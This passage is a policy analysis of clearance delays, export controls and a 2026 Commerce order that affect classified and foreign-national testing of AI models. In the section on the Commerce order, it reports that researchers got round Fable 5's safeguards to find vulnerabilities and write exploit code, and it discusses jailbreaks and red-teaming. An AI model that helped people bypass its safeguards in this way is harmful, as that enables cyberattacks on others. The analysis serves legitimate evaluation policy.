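DCSA had about 259,000 investigations waiting in the summer of 2024. It cut that to about 101,000 by March 2026, which is the main reason clearance times fell. The backlog then began to grow again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives a figure of 121,000 for April to June 2026, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter and does not explain the difference.

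Part of the new growth comes from continuous vetting. The number of alerts about existing clearance holders that needed investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in that quarter, and these cases take up staff time that is also needed for new applicants. The military and other agencies also sent more requests, some for seasonal hiring and some to raise existing jobs to a higher level.

Completing the investigations also moved the backlog to the adjudicators, who in March had 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases waiting. The effect shows in the later contractor figures, where the 243 days for Top Secret consist of 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. Hiring more investigators would do little for someone already waiting for a decision.

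Old software slows the vetting process. The Defense Department began work on a new vetting system in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it was meant to replace, and it now plans to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz found the new cost estimate reliable but the schedule still unreliable. The council expects the software to settle simple cases automatically, which would free adjudicators for the difficult ones. The council has moved the end of the wider reform from 2026 to 2028.

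These delays already affect the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the bodies that must build the classified cyber benchmark. It had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

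### A 30-day test and a 206-day wait

A government team might want an American network specialist who has never held a clearance to help with a 30-day classified review of a model, starting on 1 March 2027. If her sponsor started the paperwork that morning and her case took 206 days, she would get her Top Secret clearance on 23 September, 176 days after the review ended.

To be ready on the first day, she would have had to start on 7 August 2026. The start date would be 6 October at the faster projected average of 146 days, or 1 July at the contractor average of 243 days. Her sponsor therefore has to act about five to eight months ahead, quite possibly before the developer has finished training the model. If the work involves intelligence compartments, she should allow more time, since the Institute for Law & AI gives a range of six months to over a year for Top Secret clearance with SCI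 access.

| Route, if it starts on the first day | Published time | Days left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| New Top Secret clearance, early 2025 average | 206 days | None |
| New Top Secret clearance, 2026 projection | 146 days | None |
| New Secret clearance, 2026 projection | 82 days | None |
| Interim clearance | No average found; perhaps 24 days | Perhaps 6 |
| Transfer of an existing clearance within the Defense Department | Up to 2 days | About 28 |
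| Call-up from a reserve with clearances and appointments in place | None yet; a few days at best | Most of the 30 |

An interim clearance gives access while the full investigation continues. DCSA can grant one to a contractor's employee after reviewing the questionnaire and making some quick checks. The 24 days in the table is the council's average for a related step, the "preliminary determination" that lets someone start a high-risk job before vetting ends. About 80% of workers in vetting start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Permission to start a job is not access to classified information, so 24 days is at best a rough guide to the wait for an interim clearance. An interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data, and neither an interim Secret nor an interim Top Secret clearance gives access to intelligence compartments without the controlling agency's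 consent. Applicants with complicated foreign ties, a group that includes many leading scientists, are the least likely to get an interim clearance.

In January 2025 the President authorised interim Top Secret and SCI access of up to six months for incoming White House staff. He could presumably do the same for a few AI specialists in an emergency. The risk is that the normal process is never completed. Homeland Security News Wire, citing MS Now, reports that one presidential aide worked in the White House for more than a year without completing it. Temporary access is a reasonable risk if the investigation does follow.

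Transferring an existing clearance is by far the fastest current route. It takes up to two days within the Defense Department, but the council has no reliable figures for transfers between departments, and the intelligence agencies are still building a system to speed up their own transfers. Anyone running a test at short notice will therefore recruit people who already have clearances. Many of them will know more about weapons or network defence than about getting the best performance out of a new language model.

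### Clearing a reserve of experts in advance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps to deal with this. The government would recruit specialists from companies, universities and non-profit groups, clear them in advance and train them together. The specialists would keep their ordinary jobs, but in a crisis an agency could call them up for short periods as temporary government employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The institute suggests that the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could host the corps.

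The proposal is aimed at emergencies such as a stolen model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. It would suit routine testing at least as well, because testing is more predictable than a crisis. People in the field already know that several companies will finish new models in the coming year. This also helps with the rule on need, because a sponsor can fairly call classified testing a foreseeable need even if nobody can yet name the model. The status itself would not be new, since the Defense Department already counts people who are eligible for classified information but have no current access to it.

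The harder problems lie outside the clearance system. Even the faster hiring routes take three to six months, so a reserve whose members had clearances but no appointments would still miss a 30-day window. Conflicts of interest are a worse problem, because an engineer at an AI company may own shares in it and would be testing either her employer's product or a rival's. The institute notes that few people will sell their shares for a few weeks of government service, and that restrictions after they leave could interfere with their later work. A reserve for routine testing would probably have to draw mostly on universities, non-profit groups and federally funded research centres, and do without some of the people who know the newest models best.

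Cost is a smaller objection, because clearing a few hundred people would add very little to a system that conducts about two million investigations a year. But the reserve would not help foreign experts, since its members would need the same clearances as everyone else.

The institute also suggests cheaper steps that don't require a new institution. Agencies could keep contractors with cleared experts on retainer, make more use of interim clearances and accept each other's clearance decisions more readily. A testing body could start with the retainers.

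### British vetting times

Britain has two main levels of vetting for this kind of work. Security Check (SC) allows regular access to secret material and occasional, supervised access to top-secret material. Developed Vetting (DV) allows frequent, unsupervised access to top-secret material, and it adds a long personal interview and a closer look at the applicant's finances. As in America, individuals cannot apply for themselves.

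When the National Audit Office, the British public-spending watchdog, investigated the vetting service in 2023, the service aimed to complete most SC cases in about 25 days and most DV cases in about 95. It found that the service had regularly missed these targets during the preceding backlog. Because these are older targets, they don't show that Britain is faster today. An SC case that met its target would take most of a 30-day window, and a DV case that met its target would overrun the window by about two months.

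The larger difference is in who may apply. British vetting depends heavily on how long someone has lived in the country, because investigators need a record to check. They usually expect about five years of residence for SC and ten for DV, with some discretion. A foreign scientist who has worked in London for six years may therefore be able to get SC without becoming British, if the post is open to her nationality. After the same six years in Washington, she could get at most a limited access authorisation.

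## Export controls on what evaluators read and write

Most of what AI testers write is unclassified, so secrecy law lets people without clearances read it, but export law may still bar testers from sharing it with a foreign colleague. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the EAR, treats the release of controlled know-how or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, calls this a "deemed export". Showing someone a document or talking to them can count as a release.

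A lawyer deciding whether a foreign colleague may read a transcript first has to determine whether the law controls this kind of information and, if so, whether the Commerce Department's or the State Department's rules apply. The lawyer then has to determine whether the information is exempt because it is public or comes from open research, which country the release counts as an export to, and whether an export to that country needs a licence.

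### What counts as controlled know-how

The EAR list particular pathogens, toxins and pieces of equipment, and control the "technology" required to develop or produce them, rather than biology in general. BIS reads "required" narrowly, to mean only the information "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled characteristics. The main entry for pathogens and toxins, 1E001, covers development and production. Another, 1E351, covers disposal and seldom matters, because laboratories destroy most agents by publicly known methods.

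BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* treats publicly available methods for growing or checking a pathogen, for example, as outside the rules when the scientists using them intend to publish. Entry 1E001 might apply to a biodefence project that uses proprietary or non-standard methods not found in the scientific literature. In chemistry, BIS gives the example of research into new ways of making a listed precursor.

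A foreign scientist can enter a maximum-containment laboratory, work with a listed pathogen or operate a controlled fermenter without receiving a deemed export, as long as nobody also gives her controlled know-how. The FBI check for handling select agents is a separate requirement. One answer in the quiz at the end of the BIS guidance says that a licence is needed for technology shared "during fundamental research". This contradicts the rest of the document, and BIS has almost certainly left out a "not".

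The narrow definition helps AI testers less than it helps most scientists. A question that anyone can answer from a textbook shows little about whether a model is more useful than a library. Testers therefore want some questions that depend on unpublished laboratory experience, and these are the most likely to contain controlled know-how.

### Commerce or State

The State Department's rules, ITAR, cover "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data* (eCFR) defines this mainly as information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair or modify a "defense article" (an item on the US Munitions List). The definition excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what an item does.

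In biology, which export rules apply depends in practice on whether the content involves military modification. A transcript about producing a natural toxin probably falls under the EAR, while one about adapting an agent for use as a weapon probably falls under ITAR. A conversation can move from one subject to the other, so a single transcript may involve both agencies. Testing models on nuclear topics may involve a third agency, the Energy Department, which has its own export rules for technology used to make plutonium and enriched uranium.

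Export controls treat machine-written text the same as text written by a person. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article about work by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel are based, points out that both definitions depend on what the information can be used for. A design for a missile guidance system is equally useful to an adversary whether it comes from an engineer or a chatbot. The article also says that an expert typically needs hours to decide whether a document is controlled. A testing team can easily produce more transcripts in a day than such an expert could review in a month, so companies presumably sort them by broad category and treat doubtful ones as controlled.

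### Published information

The EAR do not cover unclassified information that has been "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Library books, open websites and talks at public conferences all count as publication. Scientists may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers if they intend to make it public once a journal accepts it.

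The exclusion for published information applies to the information, not to the document that contains it. A question set that only restates facts from published papers should be safe to share even if the testers never release the questions. If the rubric adds a specialist's unpublished advice, the exclusion does not cover that advice, even when the rest of the rubric comes from published papers. Putting a citation next to every answer helps testers avoid this problem and shows the lawyer which items need a closer look.

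It is harder to tell whether a model's answers count as published. Developers train models largely on public text, but a model may combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains. A page on a public website normally counts as published under the EAR, whereas the ITAR exclusion depends on a list of channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. Just Security argues that a reply to one user is not a publication, even if the model is open to everyone. That is debatable, since a fact that anyone can get by asking seems about as public as one in a library. But that objection does not apply to answers given in a confidential test of an unreleased model.

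### Why universities usually escape the rules

American universities employ many foreign scientists and seldom need licences for them, mainly because section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and "for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the research.

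A project can lose this protection through its contract. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory run by the University of California, tells its staff that the exclusion fails if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the project accepts citizenship limits on who may join the team. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor only checks that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, or asks for a short delay to protect a patent.

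Work for an AI company will often fail this test. A university virologist who signs a nondisclosure agreement covering an unreleased model has accepted a restriction, so the transcripts she produces don't qualify for the exclusion. Even if the contract leaves her free to publish her own findings, the exclusion doesn't cover know-how the company gives her to do the work. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* warns researchers about this kind of sponsor-supplied information. A university that restricts a project to Americans as a precaution may also lose the exclusion, which would have made the precaution unnecessary.

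Independent researchers who test public models are in a better position, but, oddly, withholding a dangerous finding can bring it under export controls. Suppose a biosecurity researcher gets an alarming answer from a public model and decides to leave it out of her paper. Under a note to section 734.8, technology from research becomes subject to the EAR once the researchers decide to keep it restricted. She could discuss the answer freely with a Brazilian student while she meant to publish everything, but she may need a licence for the same conversation once she decides the answer is too dangerous to print. She has a partial way out if she voluntarily submits the work to a US government review before publication, because it still counts as intended for publication when she releases it in line with that review.

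The narrower ITAR exclusion is for research at universities, so an AI company can't use it for its own testing. Stony Brook University reproduces a rule, apparently from ITAR, under which government-funded research does not count as fundamental if specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results. Under the EAR, such results do qualify once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. Neither exclusion covers physical samples, so a university that is allowed to email its findings to a partner abroad may still need a licence to ship the pathogen itself.

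### Whose country counts

Section 734.13 of the EAR uses the status a person obtained most recently, as BIS explains, so someone who was born in Pakistan and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. ITAR, in the wording that CustomsMobile reproduces, also counts any citizenship the person "has held", so renouncing an earlier citizenship makes no difference. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* says that the State Department also considers country of birth. The quoted ITAR rule doesn't mention birth, but people are often citizens of the country where they were born, so an employer would be wise to ask about country of birth too.

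### Who needs a licence

The Commerce Department requires no licence to share know-how for producing most listed pathogens and toxins with people from countries in the Australia Group, a 43-member body that coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. Many of the foreign specialists in this field come from members such as Britain, Canada and the EU states. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this may be enough for a company whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries.

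The allied exemption does not cover technology for producing or disposing of ricin and saxitoxin, the two toxins that the Chemical Weapons Convention places under its strictest controls. BIS's *Part 742*, which identifies the toxins only by their list numbers, requires a licence to share this technology with any country, explicitly including Australia, Canada and Britain. Ricin is a common example in discussions of AI misuse, so a British tester could quite easily come across material outside the exemption.

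A licence application for a foreign employee is intrusive but can succeed. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, an older guidance page, the employer submits the person's education, job history and military service, explains what technology she will receive, and describes how it will keep other foreign staff from seeing it. BIS's stated policy is to approve the application if the rules would allow an export to her home country, the risk of diversion is acceptable and the employer accepts the licence conditions. These normally limit her to the minimum know-how her job requires and the licence to two years.

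The employer also has to say precisely what technology the employee will receive. This is easy for a factory but hard for an AI test, because nobody knows beforehand what know-how a new model will produce. The wait for a licence is easier to deal with. A first licence can take a month or more, but it can cover repeated transfers to the same person, so a company with a stable team can apply long before the next model is ready. The delay does most harm when a team finds halfway through a test that it needs another specialist.

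ITAR offers much less relief. Exemptions exist for Canada, Britain and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues say these exclude controlled information about biological agents. The company must restrict such material to US persons or get State Department authorisation, which can take a month or more and cover several years.

### Five colleagues and three documents

Suppose an American company has a five-person biological testing team in its San Francisco office. One member is a US citizen and another is a Chinese citizen with a green card. The other three are a British citizen, a Brazilian on a work visa, and a Canadian who once held Iranian citizenship, none of whom has a green card. The team has three unclassified documents: a set of questions drawn entirely from published papers, a confidential transcript containing know-how for producing a listed toxin, and an assessment of a pathogen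 modified for military use.

| Team member | Published-paper questions | Toxin transcript (EAR) | Military-agent assessment (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | May read | May read | May read |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | May read | May read | May read |
| British citizen | May read | May read for most toxins; needs a licence for ricin or saxitoxin | Needs State Department authorisation |
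| Brazilian on a work visa | May read | Needs a licence | Needs State Department authorisation |
| Canadian, formerly Iranian | May read | Same as the British citizen | Needs authorisation, which the State Department would probably refuse |

The Chinese citizen may read everything because her green card makes her a US person, but her British colleague may not, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies. The Brazilian needs a licence for the toxin transcript because Brazil is not in the Australia Group. Under the EAR, only the Canadian's newer citizenship counts. Under ITAR, showing him the assessment is an export to Iran as well as Canada, and the State Department's general policy is to refuse exports of military data to Iran.

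These results hold only while everyone stays in the United States. If the Chinese citizen takes a laptop containing the toxin transcript to Beijing, she has exported the transcript in the ordinary sense, whatever her immigration status. The EAR allow a company to store unclassified technology on a server abroad if it uses end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards and keeps the data out of countries under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knows that a foreign colleague will use a password to read controlled material without the necessary licence needs the same permission to give her the password as to give her the material.

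A company could avoid this sorting by showing sensitive files only to US persons, but then three of these five colleagues couldn't do any work that might involve military modification.

### When a foreign tester types the prompt

Keeping old transcripts away from foreign staff doesn't solve the problem if they also use the model. Under section 734.15 of the EAR, causing a release of controlled technology "to yourself or another person" requires the same authorisation as exporting it to that recipient. On a literal reading, the Brazilian breaks this rule if she gets an unreleased model to give her controlled know-how, even if she is alone. Employers also face a risk, according to Just Security, because internal models may lack the safeguards of public versions and may be more capable, which makes foreign staff more likely to get controlled answers from them.

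The article recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, the company logs what staff ask the model, screens the people with access, restricts particular systems or files, trains everyone and audits regularly. This would work reasonably well for engineers who rarely ask about weapons, but it is harder to apply to a red-teamer whose job is to get the most dangerous answer possible. If she is British and the subject is military pathogens, her employer must get an authorisation before she starts, or have an American enter the prompts and keep the results from her.

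An American company that sends a controlled transcript to a foreign testing body such as UK AISI is exporting it. Under the EAR, many biological transcripts would need no licence for export to Britain. Some that do need one may be covered by an exception for foreign agencies working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. It seems plausible that a government testing institute would qualify, but the exception was not written for AI testing and BIS would have to agree.

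American law also limits which institute staff may read the transcript once it is in London. The EAR allow an authorised foreign organisation to share material with its regular employees from countries on a list of close allies. For employees from other countries, the organisation must have procedures against diversion and meet one of several further conditions, such as the employee holding a security clearance from the host government. A British clearance can therefore help a scientist qualify to read an export-controlled American transcript, even though it gives her no right to see American secrets.

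### Rules for hacking tools

Cyber testers deal with a different set of controls. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict tools connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs. The American version took effect in March 2022. It controls products specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

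An attack program that a model writes during a test may therefore fall outside export controls, while the tools used to run the test may be covered. Evaluators often build software that lets a model write an attack, launch it and try again. If they designed that software specially to generate intrusions, it comes close to what the rule describes. It is less clear whether general-purpose testing software is covered.

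The basic rule requires a licence for every country except Canada, but a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, removes that requirement in most ordinary cases. The exception's main limits concern sanctioned countries and certain users, especially governments, in countries the US government distrusts. The controls on know-how also exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A tester whose model finds a real flaw can use the disclosure exemption to warn a foreign software maker. The exemption fits less well if she only wants to compare the model's hacking skills with those of last year's version.

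The EAR also exclude published attack tools, and the security community publishes many. A deemed export can involve source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A company can therefore let a foreign colleague in its American office run a controlled tool without exporting it to her, but showing her the source code may be an export. Overall, a foreign network specialist should face fewer export problems than a foreign virologist, unless the work uses unpublished techniques or classified material.

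### The ban on helping weapons programmes

While the rules described so far control who receives information, the ban on US persons supporting weapons development restricts what those persons do. It covers any service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" a biological weapons effort. It also applies to nuclear and chemical weapons, missiles and certain foreign military-intelligence users. An evaluator can't rely on having used only published information, because the ban applies to her help rather than to the information.

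Bloomfield and his co-authors have a strong case that honest testing falls outside the ban. The rule targets help with someone's weapons work, and nobody in an honest test is trying to make a weapon. They worry that, until BIS confirms this, the threat of prison may deter researchers even if prosecution is unlikely.

The rule matters more for outside work. An American consultant might agree to test a foreign developer's model for biological knowledge and then learn that the developer supplies a military laboratory. Her reports would show which of the model's answers were wrong, and correcting those answers could help the laboratory. She would need legal advice before continuing, even if she did all the work abroad and never used American technology.

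### What public models already produce

The case for restricting transcripts looks weaker if anyone can get similar information from a public chatbot. To test whether they can, staff at the Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who had previously helped the State Department decide which items fall under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. Just Security reports that every model produced information likely to qualify as controlled technical data in at least one category.

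The test is useful evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. The institute describes it as a proof of concept. The items weren't designed to check whether the answers were right, and incorrect information would hardly be "required" to make anything. The institute and its expert, not the State Department, judged that the data were probably controlled. The institute has also kept the categories secret to avoid guiding people who want to evade the rules, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether any of the categories involved biological agents.

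If the finding is right, the public service may be a bigger export problem than the testing office. The institute argues that when a foreign user gets controlled data from a model, the exporter is the company that develops and runs it. A user in China cannot be the exporter, because he receives the information. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

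The main reply to complaints about export controls is that a company that could be liable for what its public model tells foreigners has a good reason to find out beforehand what the model will say. Bloomfield and colleagues make this reply themselves. On this view, removing the rules completely would weaken the pressure on companies to test.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because the incentive depends on companies expecting enforcement. The rules may also discourage testing, since a company that tests thoroughly creates a record showing that it knew its model could produce controlled data, and a cautious lawyer might prefer not to have one. The rules would encourage testing more reliably if they gave some protection from penalties to companies that tested honestly and acted on the results.

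### What companies have asked for

In a letter to the White House science office dated 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked that the Commerce and State Departments either give "general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work or confirm that companies need no authorisation. The request covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive" fields. It would let companies test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licence process, but Lehane doesn't say who would vet them or to what standard.

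Bloomfield and his co-authors propose a narrower version. They want both agencies to explain how existing licences apply to AI testing and to promise answers within a fixed time. They also want an exception for approved organisations, possibly limited to specialists from low-risk countries. These organisations would screen their staff, keep records for the government and undergo periodic audits.

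The narrower proposal is better because it would remove most of the delay for a British or Canadian specialist and still let the government check who received what. OpenAI's version would be simpler to use, but it would rely heavily on the judgement of companies in a hurry to release their products. Neither would necessarily help the Brazilian in the example, since her country might not count as low-risk and a company's vetting might not satisfy the government.

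When the Just Security article appeared, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. As of mid-August 2026, neither the EAR's list of activities that are not exports nor ITAR's definition of technical data mentioned AI safety testing. The agencies may still have acted, because they could grant relief through separate guidance or through a licence for a single company, which the public might never see.

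## Export controls on access to the model itself

The export rules on test material stop some foreign evaluators from reading particular transcripts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. The requirement lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it. Several export lawyers doubt that the department had the power to impose it.

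### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed certain questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software.

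On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company that a specific export now needs a licence. The main requirement was that Anthropic apply for an individual licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The department has sent such letters to semiconductor companies fairly regularly, typically about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

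Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering "any foreign national", including the company's own employees. The letter's term, "foreign person", is narrower because it excludes green-card holders. That difference mattered for Anthropic's staff but not for its customers. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

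On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). It also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter didn't mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 became available again first, even though it has fewer safeguards. This was presumably because officials were more comfortable with a short list of known users than with the public.

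The department lifted both controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. An American developer now has to plan for possibly losing the foreign members of its testing team suddenly.

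### What happened to testing

The table shows who needed a licence under the first two letters. It gives only the legal position, not actual access, because Anthropic had switched the models off for customers.

| Person | Either model, 12–26 June | Mythos 5, 26–30 June | Fable 5, 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder at Anthropic | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
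| British citizen on a work visa at Anthropic | Licence needed | Exempt | Licence needed |
| British citizen on a work visa at an approved US partner | Licence needed | Exempt | Licence needed |
| British evaluator at UK AISI in London | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

For four days, a British engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, although both share one underlying model. A British engineer at an approved American infrastructure company could also use Mythos 5, but a British government evaluator could not. The exemption depended on the employer, so approved organisations did not need the individual licences that export law normally requires for foreign staff. But the Chatham House commentary *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American.

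Some testing continued while the control was in force. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique that had alarmed officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. American staff and green-card holders presumably did most of Anthropic's share of this work, because their foreign colleagues could not legally use Fable 5 until the control ended.

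Anthropic has not said which tests it delayed, how many of its evaluators were foreign persons or whether it applied for individual licences. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Axios reported that the order covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, so UK AISI would have needed a licence to continue testing. It is unclear whether the institute was running a test on 12 June. It had access to Mythos 5 by late July, when it ran the model in simulated corporate networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

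The letter probably did less damage because it came three days after release, when the main pre-release tests were over. If it had come three weeks earlier, it would have removed UK AISI and Anthropic's foreign staff from testing while they were still looking for ways around the safeguards.

### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick's letter cited officials' broader fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

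That fear had some basis. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a simple trick had unlocked the same abilities in Fable 5, a hostile intelligence service could have used them through an ordinary customer account.

Anthropic denied that the trick unlocked anything of the kind. In its own tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, so applying the same standard across the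 industry would stop all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but the company ran the comparison itself and had a stake in the result, because its customers were losing access to its best products. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI has published no assessment of its own. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release, but that source is not neutral either. The government has published no technical evidence. The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic's position on this particular bypass.

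Officials seem to have used the control mainly to get Fable 5 fixed. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that the model would return to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). A private warning with a deadline might have achieved the same result without shutting out foreign testers. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the government had tried one. Their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked which tests the decision was based on, who had run them and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

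### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The four members of Congress pointed out that the act also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before officials identify a technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

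The second ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter applied it to every non-US person in the world, including people with no link to those countries or to military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities are a factual basis for fearing diversion, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

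The risk that spies will lie about where they come from is a reason for better identity checks on everyone, but it does little to explain why an American company's own Canadian employees had to stop work. A defender of the order could argue that a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade online, but a spy who can pose as a Canadian can also pose as an American and evade the order too.

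### Whether using a model is an export

A more basic objection is that remote use of a model may not be an export. A user who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer, but the weights and source code stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

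Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how the department might respond. The department's best argument is probably based on distillation, which means training a rival model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling access starts to look like handing over the technology.

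The essay compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The comparison is good, although a court might decide that distilling a model is easier and more dangerous than reconstructing a program.

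The department would also have to show that the model is "technology" required for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers could qualify as technology if they contain controlled know-how. His suggestion is close to the Law Reform Institute's argument about chatbots and military data, but it doesn't fit the letter, which required a licence for whole models and did not mention individual answers.

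According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly also have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published material, which extends to software, to defend Fable 5. That argument would have been much harder for Mythos 5, which only invited organisations could access. The essay finds the Treasury's sanctions powers an even weaker basis for the order because, although they already cover some cloud services supplied to Russia, Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

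Whether foreign evaluators receive an export depends largely on how deeply they examine the model. A red-teamer who only types prompts has a strong argument that she receives none, apart from any controlled know-how in the answers. That argument is weaker for an engineer who works directly with the weights, since access to them is probably a release of technology, according to the essay. The department would therefore have a stronger case for restricting foreign staff from the white-box tests that reveal the most about a model.

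### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use the model. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued in its complaint that the order went beyond the 2018 act and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

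Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, one of the firm's lawyers said that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She is right that the legal question remains open, because the case ended without a decision on whether remote use is an export. The department could send a similar letter at any time, and another customer would have to challenge it from the start. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, objected publicly but chose to comply and negotiate.

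### The rule on model weights

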